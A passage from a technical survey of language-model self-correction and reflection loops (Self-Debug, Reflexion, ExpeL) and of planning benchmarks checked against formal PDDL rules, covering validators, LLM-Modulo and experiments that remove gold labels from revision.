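2. The second query replaces OR with AND and returns an empty table. The explanation gives the reason: no single order can have two statuses at once.
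3. The third query finds the customers with each status separately and keeps those on both lists, which is correct.

The database returned an empty table, and the model had to interpret this without a test showing that it had failed.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks that differ in how much the model can learn about whether its answer is correct. The figures below use the best form of feedback for each model.

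| Benchmark | Tests available to the loop | Codex | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (questions to database queries) | None | 81.3 → 84.1 | 73.2 → 73.6 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | One of three per problem | 61.4 → 70.8 | 72.8 → 80.6 |
| TransCoder (C++ to Python) | All ten per problem | 80.4 → 92.5 | 77.3 → 90.4 |

The gains were larger on tasks with more tests, though the tasks differ in other ways too. On TransCoder, the gains also depended on how the loop used the tests. When the feedback indicated only that the program was wrong, Codex reached 89.3%, achieving nearly three-quarters of its total gain. GPT-4 reached only 80.9% with the same feedback, and most of its improvement came when the loop also showed it the failed tests.

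Debugging could also save queries. On Spider, Codex matched the accuracy of choosing among 16 sampled programs by debugging a single one.

### Retrying with a written lesson: Reflexion

The loops described so far improve a single answer. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) presents a loop for agents that fail at a whole task. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a model turns a failure into a written lesson. The lesson goes into a small memory that the actor reads on its next try.

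```
memory  = []
attempt = actor(task, memory)
score   = evaluator(attempt)
while score means failure and tries remain:
    lesson  = reflect(attempt, score, memory)
    memory  = the most recent lessons, including this one   # at most 1 to 3
    reset the task
    attempt = actor(task, memory)
    score   = evaluator(attempt)
return attempt
```

Shinn and colleagues call this verbal reinforcement learning. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to update the model's weights, it changes only the prompt. The memory was small because context windows were small at the time.

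In one ALFWorld game, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searches six drawers, finds a mug and a lamp on desk 1, and picks up the mug. Then it goes to desk 2, where there is no lamp, tries twice to use one, and fails. It concludes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second try it goes to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

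Remembering where the lamp was helped the agent. The advice about the order didn't, since the agent again took the mug first. The lamp's location is useful only because the game restarts with everything in the same place, so the lesson is more about one room than about examining objects.

How the evaluator worked depended on the task.

The game ALFWorld signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has gone wrong. Shinn and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that made the agent reflect and restart if it repeated an action with the same result more than three times or took more than 30 actions. In another version, a language model judged the attempt. With the hand-written rule, a GPT-3 agent using ReAct and Reflexion completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials, a success rate about 22 percentage points higher than with ReAct alone. The comparison was reasonably fair because the ReAct-only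 agent got the same restarts without the reflection. The ReAct-only agent stopped improving after six or seven trials.

On HotpotQA, the program compared the agent's answer with the gold label after each try and told the agent whether it was right, so the agent reconsidered only answers that didn't match the label. On 100 questions, GPT-4 with ReAct went from 39% to 51%, and text-davinci-003 from 30% to 55%. Retrying without reflection fixed no wrong answers, so the reflections mattered. In a related test, Shinn and colleagues gave the agent the relevant text and a record of its last attempt. Adding a written reflection raised accuracy by another 8 points. Their released code lets users switch between these options.

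**Programming.** The model wrote up to six tests of its own, ran its program against them and revised the program if any failed. It submitted only the final program, so this version of Reflexion is closer to revision than to a retry. Self-Debug, by contrast, uses the benchmark's tests, which Shinn and colleagues argue rules out a fair comparison with methods that get one submission. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% for GPT-4 alone to 91.0% with Reflexion. On 40 hard problems from the website LeetCode, it rose from 7.5% to 15.0%, or from three solved to six. On MBPP in Python, it fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

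The model's own tests explain that loss. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with only 1.4% on HumanEval, and the agent submitted those programs without checking them further. The tests also rejected many correct programs. On MBPP, 59% of the programs that failed them were correct.

A small experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems measured the effects of tests and written lessons separately. GPT-4 solved 60% on its own, 60% with tests but no lessons, 52% with lessons but no tests, and 68% with both. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so these results are suggestive at best.

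Reflexion didn't help on every task or with every model. On WebShop, where an agent must find and buy products in an online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't helpful. A weaker model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without the loop.

The design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version that also keeps at most three lessons but runs the evaluator after every action. The agent can therefore receive a lesson during an attempt and use it to revise that attempt, rather than only to retry.

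### Carrying lessons to new tasks: ExpeL

Reflexion's memory helps the agent only with its current task. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to make lessons carry over to later tasks. They compare their agent to a student who works through practice problems many times and then sits the exam once.

The agent attempts a set of training tasks, with Reflexion-style retries, and stores both its successes and its failures. GPT-4 then compares a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or looks for patterns across successes at different tasks, and keeps a list of general rules. It can add a rule, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new rule starts with a count of two and is removed if the count reaches zero, so the agent can drop bad advice. On a new task, the agent gets one try, with the full list of rules and the most similar past successes in its prompt.

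Zhao and colleagues report that this agent beat strong baselines in three domains. Their result also avoids a limitation of the ALFWorld result, because knowing where the lamp was in one room doesn't help the agent in another. The agent still needs a reliable signal of success, but during practice rather than during the test.

### Where the signal of failure came from

The four original designs used very different signals, sometimes within a single paper.

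| Method | Task | What told the loop that something was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | All seven tasks | The model's opinion of its draft |
| Self-Refine | Extra maths experiment | Gold labels |
| CRITIC | Questions | The model's opinion, after a web search |
| CRITIC | Maths | The model's opinion, after running the program |
| CRITIC | Toxic language | The Perspective score, which was also the final measure |
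| CRITIC | Variant that corrects only wrong answers | Gold labels |
| Self-Debug | Spider | The model's opinion, after running the query |
| Self-Debug | TransCoder | All ten of the benchmark's tests |
| Self-Debug | MBPP | One of the benchmark's three tests, then the model's opinion |
| Reflexion | ALFWorld | No completion signal from the game, plus a hand-written rule or a model's judgement |
| Reflexion | HotpotQA | Gold labels |
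| Reflexion | Programming | Tests written by the model |

When a tool returns an empty database table or a paragraph from Wikipedia, the model still has to decide whether its answer is wrong. A failed benchmark test already shows that it is. Calling both "external feedback" hides this difference.

Gold labels also stop the loop as soon as an answer is correct, so a correct answer can never get worse. Kamoi and colleagues classify such set-ups as unrealistic and unable to show whether models correct themselves. The TransCoder experiment has much the same advantage, because a program left the loop once it passed all ten tests.

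Even when the model judged the output, people had decided what it should look for. Madaan and colleagues wrote feedback examples for each task, and Gou and colleagues matched each task with a tool. Reflexion's limit of 30 actions works for short household games, but someone would have to choose a different limit for longer tasks.

### The argument that checking is easier than producing

The case for reflection starts from the idea that recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it, which Kamoi and colleagues identify as the hypothesis behind the simplest designs. For a loop to work, the model must also be able to check for errors and repair the ones it finds.

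A little arithmetic shows how these fit together. Suppose a model's first answers are right with probability *a*. Its critic flags a wrong answer with probability *d* and a right one with probability *f*. Revision repairs a flagged wrong answer with probability *r* and spoils a flagged right one with probability *h*. After one round, accuracy is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*dr* − *afh*.

Suppose a critic catches half of all errors (*d* = 0.5) and wrongly flags one right answer in ten (*f* = 0.1). Suppose also that revision fixes half of the wrong answers it flags (*r* = 0.5) and spoils half of the right ones (*h* = 0.5). A model that starts at 80% accuracy ends at 81%, but one that starts at 95% falls to 91.5%, because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. A stronger model therefore needs a better critic to break even. A gold label sets *d* to 1 and *f* to 0, which is why accuracy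 can't fall in those experiments.

**Checking is easier than producing on some tasks.** It is easy to confirm that (8 ÷ 2) × (14 − 8) makes 24, but finding the expression takes a search. Checking whether a sentence contains 30 given words is easier still, and Self-Refine tripled GPT-4's score on writing such sentences. But a model that misremembers a date has no easier way to check it than to remember it again. A direct test would give one model the same problems twice, once to solve and once with a proposed answer to judge, and compare its accuracy on the two.

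**Models can check their own work.** Researchers can test this by giving a model a mix of its own right and wrong answers and counting the errors it misses and the correct answers it rejects. By a rough estimate from Madaan and colleagues' maths results, ChatGPT missed at least three-quarters of its errors, because it approved 94% of answers although about 25% were wrong. If the model writes tests, a program can do part of the checking, but the tests can be wrong too, as Reflexion's results on MBPP show. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) reports a similar bias from self-written tests and finds that models do better when they look at a program's intermediate values as it runs than when they rely on whether it passed their tests.

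Giving a model reliable criticism tests whether it can repair an error once the error has been found. In an additional maths experiment, Madaan and colleagues used gold labels to send only wrong answers back for revision. Accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.9% for GPT-3.5, from 74.8% to 76.2% for ChatGPT, and from 92.9% to 93.8% for GPT-4. The models therefore repaired only about 6% to 13% of their errors, even though the labels identified every wrong answer.

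That result is weaker evidence against repair than it seems, because the label marks an answer as wrong without showing where or why. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases in which Self-Refine had failed at maths or at making code faster. They attributed 33% of the failures to feedback that put the error in the wrong place, 61% to feedback that suggested the wrong fix, and only 6% to the revision step. Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model, often couldn't follow even correct feedback, so repair does seem to require a certain level of ability.

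Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* by changing who wrote the feedback. Once the extra queries were counted, Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often gained little from repairing their own code, and sometimes nothing. The gains were substantially larger when a stronger model explained the bug. In a small study, GPT-4 also did much better with explanations from people than with its own. For those models, the hard part of checking was working out what was wrong, which a loop that only detects failure doesn't do.

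## Tests that check plans against a formal model of the task

A failed test doesn't always show what is wrong. But if a planning problem's rules are written in a formal language such as PDDL, a program can check a plan step by step and find the first step that fails. Such problems are therefore a strict test of whether language models can plan.

### What makes a plan valid

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use a standard definition of a planning task, ⟨*S*, *A*, *γ*, *s*₀, *G*⟩:

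- *S* is the set of possible states, and *s*₀ is the state at the start.
- *A* is the set of actions.
- *γ*(*s*, *a*) is the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*. It has no value if *a* is impossible in *s*.
- *G* is the set of states that meet the goal.

In these terms, a plan is valid if *γ* has a value at every step and the last state is in *G*.

In PDDL, the domain file defines *γ* by listing the preconditions and effects of each action. These are the rules of Blocksworld, where a robot arm can hold one block at a time:

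| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it; the arm is empty | The arm holds X |
| Put down X | The arm holds X | X is on the table; the arm is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on it; the arm is empty | The arm holds X; Y has nothing on it |
| Stack X on Y | The arm holds X; Y has nothing on it | X is on Y; the arm is empty |

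Suppose block C is on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. A model proposes three steps: unstack C from A, pick up A, stack A on B. The plan reads sensibly, but the first step leaves the robot arm holding C and the second requires an empty arm, so the plan is invalid. Adding "put down C" after the first step makes it valid.

VAL, the validator that most of these studies use, reports the first step that fails and which of its preconditions were not met. Checking a plan takes one pass through its steps, while finding one can require searching an enormous number of states. On small problems, an exhaustive search can prove that no plan exists, so researchers can test whether a model recognises an impossible task.

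A validator's results are only as accurate as its domain file. If the file left out the rule that the arm must be empty before it picks up a block, VAL would accept the faulty plan above.

### Why long plans fail

If each step of a plan is valid with probability *p*, independently of the others, a plan of *n* steps is valid with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step plan is valid about 36% of the time.

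| Steps in the plan | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% | 94% |
| 200 | Under 0.01% | 13% | 82% |

Real plans break the independence assumption in several ways. For example, some tasks are harder than others. A model that gets 90% of steps right on half of its tasks and 100% on the other half averages 95%, but 56% of its 20-step plans are valid because all its errors fall in the harder half.

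Some long plans also repeat a short routine. In the Gripper domain, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms, and a model that gets one trip right will probably get the others right. A task's difficulty can therefore depend little on the length of its plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had models write complete plans for tasks in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages, and in Blocksworld. The models solved 30.2% of the tasks in each domain, although the shortest solutions took 9 to 63 steps in Logistics and 4 to 14 in Blocksworld.

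The risk of failure may also come from the task as a whole. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan in very large Blocksworld tasks. Its failures were concentrated among its longest reasoning traces. This suggests that the model was reaching a limit on how much it could work through, rather than facing a fixed chance of error at every step.

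Finally, the calculation counts any attempt with a bad step as a failure. But an agent that replans after an error message may recover, and a reasoning model can correct a draft before submitting it.

### PlanBench and the first reasoning models

Valmeekam's *PlanBench* (2022) responded to claims about planning that were based on common-sense tasks, where a model might remember what people usually do. Its best-known part is a set of 600 Blocksworld tasks that involve three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 steps. A variant called Mystery Blocksworld changes the names but keeps the rules. This doesn't affect a classical planner, but a model that relies on familiar words should do worse.

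The scores below come from Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, who gave the models no worked examples.

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

The models without reasoning training failed almost completely on the disguised tasks. GPT-4 reached 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the strange names back into ordinary ones. o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did far better, but its score fell to 37% when random strings replaced the names.

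o1-preview also struggled with larger problems. It solved 23.6% of 110 undisguised tasks with 6 to 20 blocks, which needed 20 to 40 steps. It must have made more errors per step on these tasks than on the original set. Every plan in the original set had at least two steps, so its 97.8% score there implies a per-step accuracy of at least 98.9% if the rate is constant. At that rate, at least 64% of 40-step plans would be valid. The model may have made more errors because it had more blocks to keep track of, and Valmeekam and colleagues also suspected that OpenAI had capped its reasoning tokens.

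Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 tasks in both versions, taking about a quarter of a second per task on a personal computer. o1-preview took 40 seconds per ordinary task and cost $42 per 100 tasks, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports a more controlled test of names, which replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without reasoning training, wrote valid plans for 67.5% of the tasks with the original names and 40% when all the names were replaced. The renaming didn't change the shortest plan for each task, so the drop must come from the vocabulary, though the size of the drop is uncertain with only 40 tasks.

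### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

PlanBench's small Blocksworld tasks no longer separate the best models from classical planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) therefore used 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some involved hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The classical planners got 30 minutes per task.

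| Solver | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the ordinary tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks, and nearly as many of the disguised ones. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. If every step had the same, independent chance of error, a model would need 99.96% accuracy per step to have a 50% chance of writing a valid plan that long.

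The results behind these averages differ widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, compared with 30 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 in Rovers, compared with 31. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do especially well in domains with repetitive action patterns.

Changing the names also didn't fully disguise the domains. Gemini's visible reasoning showed that it often identified four of the eight from their structure alone, for example by recognising the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. But in the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names changed, so recognising a familiar puzzle can't account for most of its success.

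Newer scores on PlanBench itself are harder to interpret. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested several models on four PlanBench task sets, including Mystery Blocksworld and a disguised version of Logistics. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% to 99% of each set without help. GPT-5.4 solved 49% of Logistics, 33% of Mystery Blocksworld, 21% of a set called Depots and 7% of disguised Logistics. GPT-5.4 therefore averaged 28%, while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. Different settings, such as how long each model could reason, might explain this gap.

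The grading adds to the doubt. GPT-5-mini compared each answer with a reference solution, and its scores for the same GPT-5.4 answers varied by 6 to 10 points between rounds. A validator would have returned the same result every time and accepted any valid plan, even if it differed from the reference.

### Recognising impossible tasks

A planner should also recognize when a goal is impossible. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 small Blocksworld tasks impossible by adding a contradictory condition to the goal. o1-preview identified 27% of them as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54%. For most of the rest, it returned an empty plan without an explanation. With random names, it identified only 16% and wrongly declared 11.5% of solvable tasks impossible.

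Later models do better on some kinds of impossible task. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) altered 100 tool-use tasks in four ways and counted how often each model declined to write a plan.

| Why the task is impossible | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory constraints | 80% | 65% | 72% |
| Missing information | 40% | 43% | 19% |
| A necessary tool is gone | 75% | 65% | 16% |
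| The model can't see the image it needs | 89% | 16% | 53% |

These tests are looser than the Blocksworld ones because a model judged the answers and there was no formal description to prove that a task was impossible. Still, the differences between rows suggest that a model can spot one kind of impossibility and miss another.

### Planning prompts and reflection loops under formal rules

Few studies have tested planning prompts, reflection loops and agents against the same formal rules. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did so with 50 tasks, eight solvable and two impossible in each of five domains. Three of the domains were Blocksworld, Gripper and Logistics. The researchers created the other two, which involved assigning web traffic to servers and placing patients in hospital beds. GPT-5 translated the PDDL files into plain English, and the researchers checked its descriptions by hand before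 giving the tested models only the English versions.

In the offline tests, a model read the whole description and either submitted a complete plan or declared the task impossible. Four models tried each task with six prompting strategies, for 1,200 episodes in total. In the online tests, an agent had to look up the rules and the current state with tools and then act one step at a time. The same four models ran in three agent designs, for another 600 episodes. An action whose preconditions were not met ended the episode.

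The table shows the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each combination solved. With Step-Back, the model listed the task's constraints before it wrote a plan.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offline** | | | | | |
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 45.0% | 1,500 |
| Chain of thought | 27.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 62.5% | 4,300 |
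| Plan-and-Solve | 17.5% | 75.0% | 22.5% | 65.0% | 2,900 |
| Step-Back | 20.0% | 57.5% | 20.0% | 57.5% | 3,000 |
| Self-Refine | 7.5% | 57.5% | 22.5% | 50.0% | 7,100 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 17.5% | 42.5% | 15.0% | 35.0% | 32,300 |
| **Online** | | | | | |
| ReAct | 7.5% | 40.0% | 12.5% | 32.5% | 25,600 |
| Reflexion | 7.5% | 35.0% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 28,700 |
| ReAct with a critic | 0.0% | 35.0% | 10.0% | 32.5% | 45,100 |

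The best offline result was 77.5%, from GPT-4o with a chain of thought. Plan-and-Solve, which first asked for a list of subgoals, did about as well as chain of thought for three of the four models. Reasoning before answering may have helped, but there is little sign that arranging the reasoning as a plan helped more. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct answer and lowered the score for three models.

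Scores depended more on the model than on the prompting strategy. The four models' average scores across the six strategies ranged from 17% to 61%, while the strategies' average scores across the models ranged from 28% to 48%.

Of the failed offline plans, 89% broke a rule by including an impossible action. Far fewer followed every rule but missed the goal. A validator that only rejected impossible actions would therefore have caught most of these failures.

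Every model did worse online, where GPT-4o with ReAct scored highest at 40%. The agents had a tool for checking the current state and instructions advising them to use it when unsure, but they used it before only 7.3% of their actions.

Neither Reflexion nor the critic beat ReAct with any model. The critic reviewed each action before the agent took it, yet impossible actions ended 66% of episodes with the critic on solvable tasks, compared with 67% for plain ReAct. The critic also used some of the limited tool calls, and 15% of these episodes ran out of them, compared with 0.6% without it.

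On the impossible tasks, the models and agents recognised that no solution existed in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). Thirteen of those successes came from one Gripper task in which neither gripper could ever pick up a ball. On solvable tasks, they wrongly gave up in only one of 1,440 episodes.

### Why acting need not be worse than planning offline

An online agent might seem to have the harder job, since it has to find out about the task before it can solve it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that it can always do at least as well as an offline planner if it has enough tool calls. For any offline planner *P*, they construct an agent that works as follows:

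1. The agent makes four calls to get the task overview, the objects, the rules for each action and the current state. Together, these contain everything in the offline description.
2. It runs *P* on that description without acting, and gets either a plan or a claim that the task is impossible.
3. It carries out the plan in order and submits the result, or it submits the claim.

The simulator starts in the same state as the validator and applies the same rules, with no randomness, so if a plan is valid offline, every action works online and the last one reaches the goal. If *P* correctly reports that a task is impossible, the agent is also correct. If *P* fails, the agent can't do worse than *P*.

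A plan of *n* steps needs *n* + 5 calls: four to gather information, *n* to act and one to submit. For solvable tasks, the limit was the larger of 20 calls and three times the length of the shortest plan. The longest Logistics task needed 68 calls and had a limit of 189. Every successful offline plan in the study would have fit within its task's limit.

The poor online scores must therefore come from the agents. The proof doesn't show why they did poorly or whether ReAct with GPT-4o could have matched the offline score. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan. That would support planning first, but the study didn't test this explanation, because none of the three designs had to write a full plan before acting.

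### Limits of the October 2026 study

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none was trained for long reasoning. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose them because these prompts and loops were designed for such models. Corrêa and colleagues' results suggest that a current reasoning model would score much higher and might gain even less from a prompt that tells it to plan.

The study is also too small to confirm moderate gains. With 40 solvable tasks and a correction for multiple comparisons, an offline method had to beat the direct answer by at least 25 points to count as a reliable improvement. GPT-4o's 20-point gain from chain of thought fell short, although it solved nine tasks that the direct answer missed and failed only one that the direct answer solved. Each combination ran once, so the results don't show how much the scores vary between runs.

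Ending an episode after one impossible action is reasonable for work such as moving hospital patients, where some mistakes are irreversible. But it prevents an agent from learning from an error and trying something else, which is the main advantage of acting step by step. This rule doesn't explain the gap with the offline tests, because one impossible step also made the whole plan fail there.

The study's reflection loops differed most from the originals. Reflexion had one attempt instead of retries, and it wrote a lesson only after a malformed tool call, such as one with the wrong number of arguments, so it could not learn from a bad plan. Self-Refine could criticise only names, argument order and formatting. CRITIC was designed around outside evidence, but the study's version had no tools. The study is therefore weak evidence about the original loops.

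### LLM-Modulo: the model proposes and verifiers decide

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that language models can't plan or check plans reliably on their own but are good at suggesting them. Their proposed framework, LLM-Modulo, leaves the final decision to outside verifiers:

```
feedback = none
repeat up to n times:
    plan = model(task, earlier plans, feedback)
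    feedback = objections from all the critics
    if no hard critic objects: return plan
return failure
```

Hard critics check correctness. They can be simulators, unit tests, programs that check a budget, or plan validators such as VAL. Soft critics judge style, preference and similar matters, and can be language models. Feedback can range from a bare rejection to a full list of errors or a suggested repair.

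If the hard critics are sound and cover every requirement, the loop never returns a wrong plan. It may return nothing, though, because it can only accept plans the model proposes. If each proposal independently has a 10% chance of being valid, fifteen proposals will include at least one valid plan 79% of the time. If each has a 0.1% chance, that falls to 1.5%.

Kambhampati and colleagues report a similar pattern from tests in 2023. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, a model solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks and 70% of Logistics tasks, but only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld tasks, for which it rarely proposed a plausible plan. A better model should propose better plans. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, found that o1 models also did better with an outside verifier than alone.

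A validator can also check one action at a time. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, allowing one retry after each rejection would raise its chance of completing 20 steps from 36% to 95%. This assumes that the retries are independent and that no permitted action leads to a dead end. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend blocking impossible actions this way, but they haven't tested whether agents recover after being stopped.

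### The reply that newer models plan unaided

Corrêa and colleagues think the question of whether language models can plan is nearly settled. Their results do contradict the claim that models can't plan alone, at least in the domains they tested. Without an outside program to search for plans, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the ordinary tasks than the best classical planner in the comparison.

Bohnet and colleagues make a similar case with Gemini 3 Pro. It solved Blocksworld tasks that required collecting more than 100 blocks from different towers, while LAMA had trouble at about 25. It also solved many versions that described the blocks as an abstract graph. They argue that the model broke each problem into parts and worked through them in order.

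Their tasks suited that approach because no tower in the main tests contained more than one of the blocks the model had to collect. When each tower contained two, the model still solved about 58% of tasks, but its plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The claim that its plans were almost always the shortest possible is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, that the model solved 21% of the main tasks optimally.

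A verifier is still useful despite the results of both studies. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to solve 115 of the 360 ordinary tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' study, and a user who receives a plan needs a way to tell whether it is valid. VAL can check this with little computation, and Corrêa and colleagues used it to discard invalid plans. Classical planners also still need far less hardware. They ran on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

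Corrêa and colleagues also helped the models by giving them the full PDDL rules, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. These models could plan without a search program, but the tests didn't show whether they still needed someone to write the rules.

### Who writes the rules

In LLM-Modulo, a domain expert writes the formal rules once for each domain, using a language model to suggest actions, preconditions and effects. Users clarify each new problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop itself, partly because a person who keeps prompting a model can unknowingly steer it to the answer. They also note that replacing a verifier with a simulator doesn't avoid this human work, because someone has to write the simulator too.

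Models can do some of this work. For a travel-planning benchmark, Kambhampati and colleagues had a model list the kinds of critic needed, with light human supervision. Models then wrote working code for several of those critics. With critics in the loop, performance rose to about six times the baseline.

La Malfa and colleagues go further and have language models write both PDDL files, which a classical planner then uses to find a plan. On the four PlanBench sets, this raised GPT-5.4's average score from 28% to 98%. People still designed much of the process, including specialised prompts for repairing syntax, checking the timing of actions and adapting the files to the planner.

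The gains also depended on the task. On hard Sokoban puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% by itself and 20% when it had to use PDDL. One likely reason is that its PDDL files described the puzzle wrongly, an error that a planner or validator relying on those files can't detect. A person, or a check that doesn't rely on those files, has to confirm that the rules match what the user asked for.

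## Experiments that take away the outside check on revision

Most tasks have no formal rules that a program can check an answer against. A model that revises its work on such a task has only its own judgement, and it may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Counting criticism and revision as a single step simplifies the arithmetic. If a share *a* of answers are right, and revision repairs a share *c* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *h* of all the right ones (not only those a critic flagged), accuracy becomes

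*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

If a round of revision corrects 20% of wrong answers (*c* = 0.20) and makes 6% of right answers wrong (*h* = 0.06), a model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 57%, but one that starts at 80% falls to 79.2%. The break-even point is *c*/(*c* + *h*), here about 77%. If the rates stay the same, more rounds move accuracy towards 77% from either side, so they wouldn't help a model that starts above it.

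Researchers have to remove the gold label to find out what a loop can do without its protection, because the label sets *h* to zero.

### Removing the gold labels

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran the same loop with and without labels. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for at most two rounds. In one version, the program stopped the loop as soon as the answer matched the gold label. In the other, only the model's own review determined whether it kept its answer.

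| Model | Benchmark | First answer | After two rounds, no labels | With gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K (school maths) | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

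Without the outside check, every gain from revision became a loss. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it did change an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong one right. Some of the losses are small. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per benchmark (100 for HotpotQA), so its 2-point fall on CommonSenseQA means four fewer correct answers.

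The labelled CommonSenseQA score is also less impressive than it looks. GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of its errors, but each question has only five options, so a model that guessed at random among the remaining options after each rejection would fix half its errors in two tries. Huang and colleagues suggest that, without the labels, asking the model to find problems pushed it towards another option that also looked relevant.

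They tried to rule out bad wording as the cause by testing three review prompts on two more models, including one that said the model's answer "could be either correct or incorrect". After one round of review, GPT-4-Turbo scored 88% to 91% on GSM8K, down from 91.5%, and Llama-2-70B scored 43.5% to 58%, down from 62%. Better wording reduced the loss in accuracy, but none of the prompts improved on the original scores.

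The experiment used models from 2023, and two of its tasks are easy by current standards. Its lasting contribution is to show that a gain measured with gold labels can disappear completely when the labels are removed.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A loop without labels could fail because the model fails to find its errors or because it can't correct them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the five kinds, human annotators marked the first wrong step. The marking required no expertise, and the annotators almost always agreed.

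Models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best and was right 53% of the time. Models were more likely to report errors in solutions that had none when they examined every step separately. Each extra check is another chance for a false alarm, so checking every step raises *h*.

To test repair, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the location of the first error in its own solution. The model sampled a different step to replace the faulty one and continued from there. This repaired 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, and spoiled 0% to 11% of the right ones. Right answers could be spoiled because some solutions reached them despite a faulty step. Restarting from a random step repaired only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7% to 16% of the right ones, so knowing the error's location helped.

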